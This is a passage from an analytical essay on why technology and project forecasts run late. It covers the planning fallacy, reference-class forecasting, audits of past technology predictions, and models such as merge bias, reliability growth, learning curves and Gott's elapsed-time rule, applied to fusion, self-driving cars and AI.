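In the third study, students thought aloud while making a prediction. Plans for the task made up 71% of these thoughts, past experiences 7% and possible problems 3%. Most of the students could remember missing an earlier deadline they had set themselves when Buehler and colleagues asked about one. But they tended to blame something temporary and specific to that occasion, more than they did when explaining a friend's delay. Merrow and colleagues had noticed the same habit in chemical companies. After a bad project, managers would investigate, identify the immediate cause and conclude that "it won't happen again".

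The computer exercise tested whether remembering the past would improve students' predictions of when they would finish. The exercise took about an hour, and they had one or two weeks to do it. Some students first described how close to the deadline they usually finished and were told to bear this in mind, but their predictions were no more realistic than those of students who got no prompt. Another group worked out when they would finish if they behaved as usual, then wrote a plausible story in which that happened. This group's average prediction was almost exactly right.

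Their individual predictions were no more accurate. The typical miss was 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 for students who got no prompt. The exercise had replaced predictions that were mostly too early with a mixture of too early and too late. That helps somebody planning many projects, because the errors roughly cancel, but it is much less useful for predicting when one particular project will finish.

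Later research has mostly confirmed the bias. *Backward planning* cites studies that found it in personal, academic and work tasks, although Buehler and Griffin wrote several of those studies. The evidence for proposed cures is weaker. In one earlier experiment, students reportedly became more realistic after listing reasons why they might do badly in an exam. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018) tried to repeat it in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* and found no such effect.

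### Honest optimism or understatement

In Kahneman's explanation, planners believe their own forecasts. But Flyvbjerg concluded in his early work on transport projects that promoters knowingly understate costs because low estimates win approval. He has since treated both honest error and deliberate understatement as causes.

The main argument that planners understate costs deliberately is that their forecasts have not improved. Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure projects history of understated costs and overstated benefits* (2021) describes data from 1927 to 2013, collected by Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester, in which average costs exceeded forecasts for every type of project and the overruns hardly changed over time. If the errors were honest, planners should have noticed and corrected them decades ago.

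But the RAND study also found no improvement over about 12 years, and it offers reasons that don't involve deception. Many companies did not keep records of their old estimates, or kept them and never analysed them. The usual methods worked reasonably well for most of their plants, which were routine. And the 1970s brought so much inflation and new regulation that companies could always blame something other than their estimating methods.

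Comparing forecasters' public and private statements would give better evidence. If a company's internal schedule has a later date than its press release, optimism can't explain the difference. Investigators sometimes obtain such documents, but usually only after a project has gone badly wrong. The ITER Organization's admission that some of its planning was "too optimistic" is compatible with either explanation.

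Another test is to remove the reward for a low estimate and see whether the bias disappears. Buehler and colleagues did a version of this in their second study. They told half the students that the purpose was to check the accuracy of their predictions, which gave them a reason to be careful, but those students were just as optimistic as the rest. The students put the chance of finishing their academic work on time at 74% on average, but only 37% did. No decision to fund or cancel their work depended on these estimates, so honest optimism is enough to produce a large bias.

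The RAND data allow a rougher test. Once a company had paid for a full design, it had normally committed itself to building the plant, so there was less to gain from a low figure. The estimates made when the design was nearly complete were still 7% too low on average. There were 24 of them, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points:

standard error = 8 ÷ √24 ≈ 1.6 percentage points

The shortfall is more than four times the standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Some of the bias therefore remained after most of the reward for understating costs had gone. The much larger errors in earlier estimates don't prove that people were understating costs before approval, because early estimators also knew far less.

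Managers also pushed some estimates down, in several cases by rejecting them as too high and sending them back. The estimators then cut the allowance for surprises and replaced cautious assumptions with optimistic ones, and the new figure was usually even further from the final cost. Merrow and colleagues left these cases out of their analysis, so these rejections don't explain the errors they report.

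Both causes can easily operate in one project. An engineer might sincerely believe in a four-year schedule, then come to believe in a three-year one because a manager who needs funding asks for it. Companies distrusted estimates from the developers of new processes both because the developers had something to sell and because few of them had ever built a plant.

Competition can produce late projects even when nobody is biased. Suppose three teams propose machines that would each take ten years to build, and they estimate seven, ten and thirteen years. The estimates are right on average, but if the funder picks the shortest schedule, the chosen project will run three years late. An investor choosing among fusion or AI companies faces the same problem.

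### A reference-class estimate

Both explanations support the same remedy: base the forecast on what happened to similar projects and give less weight to what the planners say about this one. Kahneman and Tversky proposed the idea, and Flyvbjerg turned it into a working method called reference-class forecasting. The forecaster collects similar past projects (the reference class), lists how far each overran, and adjusts the new plan to match.

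Suppose a team plans to build a machine in four years, and ten similar machines overran their schedules by these invented amounts:

−5%, 0%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 90%, 150%, 300%

The median lies halfway between the fifth and sixth values:

median overrun = (30% + 45%) ÷ 2 = 37.5%

median forecast = 4 × 1.375 = 5.5 years

A funder who wants a date that eight out of ten past projects would have met needs the eighth value:

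80% forecast = 4 × 1.9 = 7.6 years

The mean overrun is 70%, which gives 6.8 years. It is well above the median because one project took four times as long as planned. So a single "expected" date can mislead, and the forecaster should say whether it is the mean or the median.

Now suppose two more machines belong in the class but are still unfinished, one already 100% over schedule and the other 200%. With twelve projects, the median lies between the sixth and seventh:

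median forecast = 4 × (1 + (45% + 60%) ÷ 2) = 4 × 1.525 = 6.1 years

The forecaster can calculate this without knowing when the unfinished machines will be finished, because both are already past the middle of the list. Covering at least 80% of twelve projects means covering ten, and the tenth value is now 150% or more, so the cautious forecast rises from 7.6 years to at least 10. Leaving out the unfinished projects would have barely changed the median but badly understated the risk of a long delay.

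Choosing the class is harder than doing the arithmetic. A company that plans to build a fusion power plant in ten years might compare it with nuclear plants, whose average delay of 65% would give 16.5 years. If it compared its small factory-made reactors with solar farms instead, it could keep the ten-year estimate. No fusion power plant has been finished, so nobody can say from experience which comparison is right. A forecaster who benefits from an early date can get one by choosing a class with small delays.

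Using measured features of the project leaves less room for this. The RAND formula is in effect a reference-class forecast that adjusts for how new and how well defined each plant is. It was within five percentage points for almost half of the estimates in the sample and within 15 for 94% of them. A simple average of all the plants would have hidden the difference between a routine plant and a pioneering one.

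### Approved projects are not research forecasts

All of these project records start from a plan that somebody considered ready to fund. A forecast that fusion or human-level AI will arrive by a certain year usually has no design, site or budget behind it. It would score as undefined on the RAND scale, the level at which estimates were worst. Even the least defined plants in the RAND sample were ones that companies eventually built.

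The NASA data likewise stop at level 4, and no programme in the sample started near level 1. Extending the curve down to level 1 gives an average delay of 470%, which would turn a ten-year plan into 57 years, but no data support that figure. It is reasonable to expect larger delays for less mature technologies, but these records can't show how much larger.

The student experiments resemble a decades-long programme even less. The computer exercise needed only an hour of work, yet students took almost a week to finish it, so what they misjudged was when they would get round to it. A laboratory that can't make a material survive has a different problem, and recalling old essays gives no information about how often that happens. Students also work alone and to a known deadline, while a long programme depends on many teams and on budgets that change with each government.

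A 1970 study cited by Buehler and colleagues falls between these extremes. It found that professional engineers consistently underestimated how long equipment overhauls in power stations would take. The engineers worked in teams on familiar machines, and the work required no new science. The bias therefore extends beyond students, but overhauls last weeks or months, and the crews had done them before.

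## Audits of old technology forecasts

Many case histories reflect selective memory. Researchers can avoid this by auditing old forecasts, starting from a list and checking what happened to each one. Some audits have found that events came early about as often as late. Much of the disagreement between these audits and the case histories comes from how the auditors treated events that never happened.

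### A hundred predictions for the year 2000

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright had a panel of experts score the forecasts for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002). About 80% of those in computers and communication were right, but less than about 50% were right in the other eight fields.

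*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) explains how Albright scored 100 forecasts. Eight experts rated each one from 1 (a remarkable prediction that came true) to 5 (absurd). A 2 meant a good prediction that came true, and a 3 meant that it might still happen. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 passed. This rule is strict, since a forecast rated 2 by seven experts and 3 by the eighth averages 2.125 and fails.

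Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. They also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations, with odds of up to five to one in favour (83%), and Muehlhauser infers that they gave everything on the main list a higher chance. If so, they expected more than 83 successes and got about 45. All the forecasts had the same deadline, so nearly all the failures were innovations that came late or never.

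Some of the failures had little to do with engineering delays. One of the worst-rated forecasts was the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. American engineers blasted out a huge crater with a nuclear bomb in 1962, but people objected to the fallout. Some of the successes were easy to predict. "Pervasive business use of computers" was among the best-rated forecasts, but many large companies already had computers in 1967. Muehlhauser notes that nobody asked other experts at the time how likely each innovation seemed, so there is no baseline for judging how much skill the forecasts required.

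### Early as often as late

Albright's panel judged whether predicted events had happened by a deadline. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also measured how far off the dates were. They verified 310 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). They counted a forecast as a success if the event came early or late by no more than 30% of the forecast horizon. A ten-year forecast made in 1990 would succeed if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

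*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 38% of forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did. Of nine features that Fye and colleagues examined, only the horizon and the forecasting method had a significant effect. Experts made the largest number of forecasts whose events eventually happened, while quantitative methods gave the most accurate dates, so Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when.

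They also found that forecasters' dates were too late as often as they were too early. *Some historical evaluations of forecasting* reports that a 2012 follow-up verified 1,055 forecasts and found that dates were more often too late. Taken at face value, this means technologies tend to arrive earlier than forecast.

In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Mullins applied the same 30% rule to forecasts with horizons of ten years or more. The foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned this audit, and Mullins had worked on both earlier ones. The forecasts came from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including United Nations reports, two NASA studies and *The Limits to Growth*. Of the 423 forecasts Mullins analysed, 36% were successes. Mullins concluded that long-term forecasts were equally likely to be too early or too late.

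The table gives the results for the five methods with the most forecasts.

| Method | Forecasts | Event had happened by 2018 | Within 30% of horizon | Mean signed error, years (negative = early) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 67% | 49% | +0.6 |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 69% | 42% | −0.4 |
| Models | 107 | 59% | 38% | −1.4 |
| Scenarios | 128 | 50% | 31% | −0.8 |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 33% | 17% | −6.3 |

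Here experts did worst at predicting whether something would happen, the opposite of what Fye and colleagues found. Nearly all of these expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study that made some bold predictions, so the result may not apply to experts in general. It still makes Fye and colleagues' finding less certain.

### Where the late forecasts went

Two-thirds of what the experts predicted had not happened after more than half a century. Their average error of −6.3 years still suggests that they were too cautious, because the average includes only events that have happened. Mullins explains in an appendix that a signed error cannot be calculated for the others.

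Of the 423 forecasts, 236 were for events that had happened and 187 (44%) were for events that had not. If early and late arrivals were equally common among the 236, at most 118 events came early, or 28% of the sample.

A 1976 NASA report forecast that by 2000 the US space programme would be able to provide fully recycling life support for large crews in space or on the Moon. It still could not in 2017, so the capability was at least 17 years late, but the forecast's error is blank in Mullins' database. The same report forecast that spacecraft would return more data than they had in 1974, and the database lists an error of half a year for that forecast.

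The omission matters most for the experts. Nearly all of their forecasts named dates no later than 2000, so the 39 that had not come true were at least 17 years late when Mullins' team checked them. Including them at that minimum gives:

mean signed error ≥ (19 × (−6.3) + 39 × 17) ÷ 58 ≈ +9.4 years

Forecasts that looked six years too cautious were at least nine years too optimistic once the missing events were counted. Fye and colleagues probably left out such events too, because Mullins reused tests developed for the earlier audits.

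The same correction would be less meaningful for the full sample, because Mullins' 187 missing events include failed forecasts of economic growth and population, for which "late" may mean very little. If a country's economy never grows at the forecast rate, the forecaster was wrong about the rate, and changing the date would not correct the forecast.

Websites that collect probability forecasts also score forecasts of events that don't happen. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* examines two such sites, PredictionBook and Metaculus. Users of both overestimated the chance of a yes answer, and the bias seemed to be larger for longer-range forecasts. Many of the questions have nothing to do with technology, but the result fits the idea that scoring only completed events hides optimism.

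### Other problems with the long-term audit

Only 128 of the 435 forecasts that Mullins verified were about technology, and more than half were about population or the economy. We can learn little about whether engineers finish on time from a forecast of how many people will live in cities. The technology forecasts succeeded about as often as the rest, at 37%, but more than half of them may come from the two NASA studies, whose forecasts were unusually accurate.

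Mullins also left 43% of the 761 assessable forecasts unverified, because time ran out or the information was missing. A report that something happened is often easier to find than proof that it never did, so the unverified group could contain more failures than the verified one.

Vague wording causes errors in both directions. The 1964 RAND study predicted that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, also by Muehlhauser, notes that the prediction came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

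Some events in the database are dated earlier than the forecasts themselves. The RAND study predicted a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, and the checkers matched it to the bazooka of 1942. Mullins removed this case and 11 other extreme errors, nine of them on the early side, but similar ones remain. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that three tracking stations would have in 1985. The stations already had those antennas in 1972, so the event counts as 13 years early, although the forecaster may have meant only that nothing would change. Other forecasts of no change have an error of zero.

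Mullins' claim that every method beats guessing is also unreliable. Mullins calculated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time, but the experts succeeded only 17% of the time. The statistical test checked whether each method was significantly worse than guessing, so a method could pass even if it was no better than guessing, or slightly worse.

The apparent stability over longer horizons has a simpler explanation. Forecasts of exactly ten years succeeded 34% of the time and those of more than 20 years 37%, so the longer ones seem just as good. But the 30% rule allows a thirty-year forecast a much wider window. Under Mullins' model of guessing:

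chance of a lucky success, 10-year forecast = 7 ÷ 59 ≈ 12%

chance of a lucky success, 30-year forecast = 19 ÷ 59 ≈ 32%

The numerators are the widths of the windows in years, and 59 is the number of years in which the event could occur. By this measure, the ten-year forecasts were nearly three times as good as guessing and the longest ones only slightly better. But Muehlhauser finds the model of guessing unconvincing and advises against drawing major conclusions from any of the audit's results.

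### Military forecasts for 2020

Kott and Perconti's audit gives the most favourable results of any audit of long-range forecasts. They collected 81 forecasts of military technology for around 2020 from five works published between 1991 and 2000, including an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists, at least four to each forecast, scored the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average score was 0.76.

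Forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors, communications and electronic warfare, scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.65 for forecasts about weapons, vehicles and protection. Sensing forecasts scored 0.95, while those about weapons that fire at visible targets scored 0.50. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in 20, even under Kott and Perconti's stricter definition of a valid forecast.

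The scoring was generous in some ways. A technology earned full marks if a finished system had passed its tests in any developed country, if somebody was selling it, or if anybody was using it even experimentally, and it did not need to be affordable or common. A system that arrived 15 years early scored as well as one that arrived on time, and a partly correct forecast earned part of a mark. Kott and Perconti also excluded statements too vague to assess. Both were senior managers at the Army's research laboratory and used the results to argue that long-term forecasts can guide research spending.

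Some of the original forecasts were conditional, for example that a technology might be available by 2020 if research made enough progress. Kott and Perconti dropped such conditions and scored the forecasts as unconditional. This part of their scoring was harsh, because a forecast could lose marks when its condition had failed.

### Why the audits and the case histories disagree

The choice of milestone explains part of the conflict. Google's 2012 promise of self-driving rides was met three years late if the milestone is a driverless public service, but under Kott and Perconti's rule the earlier test rides would count as a success. The military audit checks whether a technology exists, while people who complain that a technology is late usually mean that the public can't buy it yet.

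Most of the documents in Mullins' audit came from governments, the United Nations and research institutes, which had less to gain from predicting an early date than the developers in the case histories did.

The audits give no reason to trust long-range technology dates. Fye and colleagues found that 86% of forecasts looking more than ten years ahead missed a fairly wide window, and more than half of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts did not come true within 33 years. The claim that early and late errors balance has much weaker support, because it depends on leaving out forecast events that had not happened.

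### What the better record of computing rests on

Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti all found that forecasts about computing or information did better than others. Albright attributes this to "sustained trends of increasing capabilities and declining costs" that were already visible in 1967, so forecasters could extend them. Fye and colleagues could not explain the difference from their data, and Kott and Perconti call the reasons "far from obvious".

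Two of the documents in Mullins' audit allow a rough test of Albright's idea. Both are NASA forecasts of space technology up to 2000, produced in the mid-1970s. In the one that used quantitative trends, 19 of 28 forecasts (68%) were right, compared with 15 of 37 (41%) in the one that relied on qualitative judgment. This supports extending measured trends, but the evidence comes from only two documents. Mullins' team also had to interpret most of the quantitative report's forecasts to a moderate degree, which may have raised its score.

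Computing forecasts may also have been easier to get right because of their wording. The best-rated items on Kahn and Wiener's list include cheap, high-capacity communication, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes". Any of those methods, or another one, would have made the forecast true. Human hibernation, among the worst-rated items, has no such substitutes. Forecasting a result is safer than forecasting the method that will produce it, as with chips and lithography.

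A 2022 forecasting tournament showed the same difference between information and physical technologies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the first results from its 169 experts and skilled forecasters. Participants underestimated progress on AI tests but overestimated two climate technologies. The experts' median forecast for machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air was 600,000 tonnes a year by 2024, and the actual figure was about 10,000. Individual participants also failed to beat a rule that extended current trends, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

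These audits give some reason to trust AI forecasts that extend a measured trend, such as the cost of computation. Forecasts for information technologies have repeatedly been more accurate than those for physical technologies, and in the 2022 tournament AI advanced faster than expected. But even a measured trend can flatten. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that forecasters predicted a score of about 90% on a coding test, but the best systems reached about 80%.

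Forecasts of what computers will be able to do have a weaker basis than forecasts of their cost or speed. The 1964 RAND study forecast "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Computers became vastly cheaper and faster by then, but nobody could have worked out from those trends how much computation such a machine would need, or even what would count as one. *Futurist predictions* puts the accuracy of Ray Kurzweil's predictions, which relied heavily on exponential trends continuing, at 7%. Kurzweil's own count is far higher, so the score depends heavily on who does the grading.

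Self-driving cars are a more recent example. Computing got cheaper throughout the 2010s, and computer vision improved greatly. A forecaster who extended those trends in 2016 would have been right about both, but could still have believed Ford's promise of a driverless ride service by 2021, which Ford did not keep.

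## Models of why the last part takes longest

In 2016 a forecaster could be right about computing and still be wrong about Ford's driverless taxis, because the service also needed several other things to work. Five mathematical models can explain a missed date, and the simplest covers this case. The others cover rare failures, parts that depend on each other, measured trends, and cases where a forecaster knows only how long people have been trying. The five models predict different patterns of error, so a technology's records can help show which one applies.

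### Required parts

Suppose a machine needs five new parts, and each has an even chance of being ready by its planned date. If their delays are unrelated:

chance that all five are ready = 0.5^5 ≈ 3%

A plan that depends on five parts will nearly always be late, even when none of the estimates is biased, because the parts that are ready early have to wait for the slowest one. If the errors in the five dates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one year, the last part will arrive 1.16 years late on average.

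Schedulers call this merge bias. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, guidance from the US government's audit office, gives the example of an electrical test and a plumbing test that each have a 60% chance of finishing on time. Both do so only 36% of the time, and a third such test lowers the figure to 22%. The guidance also describes a Coast Guard ship with 57 activities leading into its delivery milestone. If none of them had any slack, an even chance of meeting the milestone would require each activity to be on time with a probability of:

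0.5^(1/57) ≈ 98.8%

The schedule had 3,920 activities left, and a management review had identified one risk.

GAO's examples illustrate the arithmetic but don't show how much delay it causes. The chemical plants RAND studied give the model some support. Each unproven step lowered a plant's output, while the total number of steps made no difference. This fits the model, because a proven step almost always works and so hardly changes the overall odds. Apollo met its deadline despite having a huge number of new parts, but NASA's leaders had asked for extra time.

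Real delays are rarely unrelated. A budget cut can hold up all five parts at once, and if they were always late or on time together, the chance of success would go back up to 50%. Backups help too. With two independent candidates for each part, each with an even chance:

chance that all five are ready = (1 − 0.5²)^5 ≈ 24%

The atomic bomb project bought this kind of insurance when it built plants for three ways of separating uranium.

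### Reliability growth

A machine with all its parts in place may still fail too often. In 1964 J. T. Duane studied tests of aircraft accessories and plotted the total number of failures against total test time, with both axes on logarithmic scales. The points fell roughly on a straight line. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a review of the US Defense Department's methods, gives the standard formula, which is equivalent to:

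failure rate = k × T^(−a)

Here T is the cumulative testing time, k is a constant, and a measures how fast reliability improves. According to NIST's *Power law (Duane) model*, from the US standards agency, a usually lies between 0.3 and 0.6 in industry. To cut the failure rate tenfold, engineers have to multiply their total testing by:

10^(1/a) = 100 when a = 0.5

The factor is about 46 when a is 0.6 and more than 2,000 when a is 0.3. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA paper, explains that returns diminish because the remaining faults are rarer and take longer to appear. The same is true of the faults that remain in self-driving cars.

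Early progress can therefore badly mislead a forecaster. Suppose engineers test at a constant pace and a is 0.5. The failure rate halves between the end of year 1 and the end of year 4. A forecaster who assumes it will keep halving every three years will expect it to take about ten years to fall to a tenth of its level at the end of year 1, but it will take 99 years.

Each tenfold cut takes the same amount of time only if total testing grows exponentially. If a is 0.5, each cut requires a hundredfold increase in total testing, which takes 6.6 years if the total doubles every year. Karpathy's pace of about two years per nine in self-driving would require the total to grow tenfold every year.

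Many engineers have found lines like Duane's in their own data, according to NIST. Extending such a line to predict future reliability is riskier. The National Research Council panel declined to support using these models to predict when a system will become reliable enough without thorough validation first. It expected validation to show that they cannot predict reliability "past the very near future".

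One reason is that reliability depends on operating conditions. Engineers may fix every fault they find in cold weather, then find that reliability falls in the heat. Reliability can also be much higher in laboratory tests than in later field tests. In some programmes, reliability stops improving well below the target while engineers keep finding new kinds of failure. More testing alone won't bring these programmes up to the target, and they may need a major redesign.

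### Design complexity

In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009), McNerney, Farmer and colleagues modelled why some technologies improve faster than others. The technology in their model consists of components, each with a cost. In each attempt at innovation, engineers pick a component at random and draw new random costs for it and for all the components that depend on it. They keep the change only if the total cost of these components falls.

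The simplest case is a single component whose possible costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the cost is 0.5, half of all new ideas would lower it, but at 0.01 only one in a hundred would. Each success halves the cost on average, which makes the next success about twice as hard to find. After t attempts, the average cost is 1 ÷ (1 + t).

When a change affects d components at once, engineers need low costs for all of them together, which is much less likely. In the long run:

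cost ∝ attempts^(−1/(γd))

The symbol γ (gamma) stands for how hard a single component is to improve. The table shows the simple case, in which γ equals 1.

| Components each change affects (d) | Cost after attempts double | Attempts needed for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10 times as many |
| 3 | 79% | 1,000 times as many |
| 10 | 93% | 10 billion times as many |

The total number of components doesn't affect the long-run rate, so a large machine can improve quickly if engineers can change its parts separately.

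In most real designs, some components are more interconnected than others. The worst bottleneck is a component that is hard to improve either directly or by changing another component that affects it. It eventually accounts for most of the cost. The cost then falls in sudden drops separated by long flat stretches. During a flat stretch, a forecaster can't easily tell whether progress has paused or ended.

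McNerney and colleagues checked their formula with simulations and proposed testing it on real products by comparing each product's cost history with a chart of which parts affect which others. They warned that γ is difficult to measure separately. Real engineers don't choose changes at random, and knowledge of earlier designs should help them do better.

Fusion offers some indirect evidence. Tang and colleagues at ETH Zurich studied how a technology's features relate to its experience rate, the percentage by which its cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. They link fusion plants' large size, high complexity and need for customisation to rates of 2–8%. IET's *Fusion power may struggle to compete with renewables on cost* quotes Tang as finding "a large discrepancy" between that range and earlier assumptions. At 8%, cumulative production must grow about 320-fold to halve the cost,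 compared with about ninefold at 20%.

These results support the general idea that complex technologies improve slowly, but they don't test the formula, because size or customisation could explain the low rates instead.

### Learning curves and trends

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright described how aircraft became cheaper as factories built more of them. Wright's law is:

cost = c₁ × y^(−α)

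Here c₁ is the cost of the first unit and y is cumulative production. A typical α is 0.32, which makes the 200th unit cost 80% as much as the 100th.

If production grows exponentially, Wright's law and a generalised Moore's law both predict that costs will fall by a steady percentage each year, so the two are difficult to tell apart. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' forecasts usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

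How far such forecasts miss is the subject of work by Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?* They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed average amount (the drift) plus a random shock, and later years don't cancel the shock out. For a forecast t years ahead based on m years of data:

error variance ≈ K² × (t + t²/m)

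K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The t term arises because future shocks accumulate. The t²/m term comes from errors in estimating the drift, and it shrinks as the record gets longer.

Their solar forecast shows how large the errors can be. In 2013 they had 33 years of price changes, with a drift of about −0.10 a year and a K of 0.15. For 2030, 17 years ahead:

t + t²/m = 17 + 289 ÷ 33 ≈ 25.8

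typical error = 0.15 × √25.8 ≈ 0.76

At a drift of 0.10 a year, an error of 0.76 equals 7.6 years of progress. A forecast of when solar panels would reach the expected 2030 price could therefore have been seven or eight years too early or too late.

Even that understates the uncertainty, because Farmer and Lafond found that an unusually good or bad year tends to carry over into the next. Allowing for this raises the typical error to about 1.03. It also raises the chance of solar panels costing more in 2030 than in 2013 from about 1% to the 5% they report.

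They tested the method by making 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies from many past dates, using only the previous six years of prices and forecasting up to 20 years ahead. After they allowed for the carry-over, the errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts. They found no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though far fewer records are long enough to check.

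Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because they showed no significant improvement over their full records. One was nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which to drop, so real forecasts would probably have been more optimistic than the test suggests. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, so the steepest trends were the hardest to forecast precisely. The remaining 53 all had a cost history, which fusion power still lacks.

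### When only the elapsed time is known

A forecaster with no cost history or failure data may know little more than how long people have been trying. Turchi recalled that the predicted wait for fusion grew as the research went on, and described it as a problem "where the only time scale is the elapsed time".

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule in 1993 that turns elapsed time into a forecast. If something has lasted A years:

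chance that it lasts at least t more years = A ÷ (A + t)

The chance is 50% when t equals A, so the median time remaining equals the time already elapsed. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, reached the same formula for an event that hasn't happened yet. Suppose people have been working on fusion power for 70 years:

chance that it arrives within 10 years = 1 − 70 ÷ 80 = 12.5%

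chance that it arrives within 30 years = 1 − 70 ÷ 100 = 30%

The median wait is another 70 years, and there is a one-in-20 chance of waiting more than 1,330 years. Each year that passes without the technology makes the median date two years later.

Gott argued that an observer is unlikely to come across something at a special moment in its life, so half of all things should be in the first half of their lives. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, agrees that this works for something of unknown age, but argues that once the age is known, the forecast depends on how long such things usually last. Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six oldest that it would not reach twice its current age. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of reaching it, and Caves offered him two-to-one odds, but Gott declined. By 2008 all six dogs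 had died. Caves concludes that the rule is appropriate only when nobody can identify any relevant time scale.

Electric rocket propulsion doesn't meet that condition. It once attracted the same thirty-year joke as fusion, but it is now in regular use. Turchi thinks it helped that engineers could test in short, frequent rounds, which gave progress its own time scale. Useful fusion experiments may be too large and expensive for that, although Turchi, who works at Compact Fusion Systems, sees some hope in smaller designs.

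The rule can also greatly overestimate the chance of early success in a young field. After one year of research without success, it gives a 50% chance of success in the second year, even if the work will obviously take decades. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using it in such cases.

Published fusion forecasts don't follow the pattern Turchi remembers. In the figures from Takeda and colleagues, the expected wait shrank between 2003 and 2023, although fusion research was 20 years older by then. Those figures are weak evidence, and they measure what people expected, whereas Gott's rule is about when things happen.

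Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied actual waiting times. They found dates for 144 conjectures, of which mathematicians had settled 60 and left 84 open. The simplest model that fitted was a constant 1% chance of a solution each year, which gives:

median time remaining = ln 2 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 69 years

This figure is the same for conjectures of any age, whereas Gott's rule would give a ten-year-old conjecture ten more years and a 200-year-old one 200 more. But the evidence against the rule is weak. Other distributions fitted about as well, the list probably left out many conjectures that mathematicians solved quickly, and the number of mathematicians grew throughout the period.

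### How the predicted errors differ

Plans that depend on every required part being finished run late on average, by a roughly predictable amount, so planners can correct for this by adding slack. Trend forecasts can be too early or too late, and their errors grow with the forecast horizon. They tend to predict dates that are too early only if the trend slows. Reliability growth and design complexity fall between these two cases. A forecaster who knows the power law and how fast testing or research will grow can get the date about right, but one who extends the early rate of improvement will be much too optimistic.

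Under the elapsed-time rule, the forecast date keeps moving later until the technology arrives. Later dates are poor evidence that forecasters are incompetent, because anyone who checks before the technology arrives will see only failed forecasts, even if the rule is accurate and half of all technologies arrive by their median date.

A constant yearly chance matches the old fusion joke even better. If the chance of success is about 2.3% every year, the median wait is always 30 years:

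ln 2 ÷ 0.023 ≈ 30 years

If fusion's chance of success were the same every year, it would be "always 30 years away" until it arrived. But fusion research accumulates results, so that chance has presumably changed since the 1950s.

Different models can also apply to the same technology at different stages. Elapsed time may be the best guide before a proof of principle, required parts matter most while engineers build a full demonstration, and reliability growth matters most before customers can depend on the product. Cost trends become useful once the product is being manufactured and sold. Solar panels had been on sale for decades when forecasters underestimated them, but fusion has not reached that stage, so a trend that worked for solar is of little use in forecasting fusion's first power plant.

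### Records that would tell the models apart

| Model | Records needed | Pattern that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Required parts | Planned and actual dates for every part | Most parts are close to schedule, but the whole is late |
| Reliability growth | Failures and total testing under similar conditions | The failure rate falls in a straight line when both axes are logarithmic |
| Design complexity | A chart of which parts affect which, and the cost of each | The most entangled parts make up a growing share of the cost |
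| Learning curves and trends | Cost and production for each year | Cost falls steadily on a logarithmic scale, and past forecasts missed on both sides |
| Elapsed time | Start and arrival dates for many similar technologies, including unfinished ones | The yearly chance of arrival falls in proportion to age |

A single technology can't test the elapsed-time rule, because it has only one arrival date. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) describes a method for large groups, developed for extinct species, that plots the share surviving against age. A straight line means that the yearly chance of extinction is constant if only the vertical axis is logarithmic, or that it falls with age, as Gott's rule requires, if both axes are. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) derives the second pattern, a power law, from the assumption that expected remaining life is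 proportional to age.

When production grows steadily, falling costs are consistent with both Wright's law and a simple time trend. Years in which production stalls are more informative. If costs keep falling at the usual rate in those years, the time trend fits better, and if they level off, Wright's law does.

Short records are the other difficulty. Suppose a self-driving fleet adds a fifth to its total mileage in three months. With a at 0.5, its failure rate should fall by:

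1 − 1.2^(−0.5) ≈ 9%

A few difficult new streets could hide an improvement that small. To measure *a* properly, the company would need comparable records from at least a tenfold increase in mileage, during which the failure rate should fall by about two-thirds.

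## How forecasts from AI scaling are built

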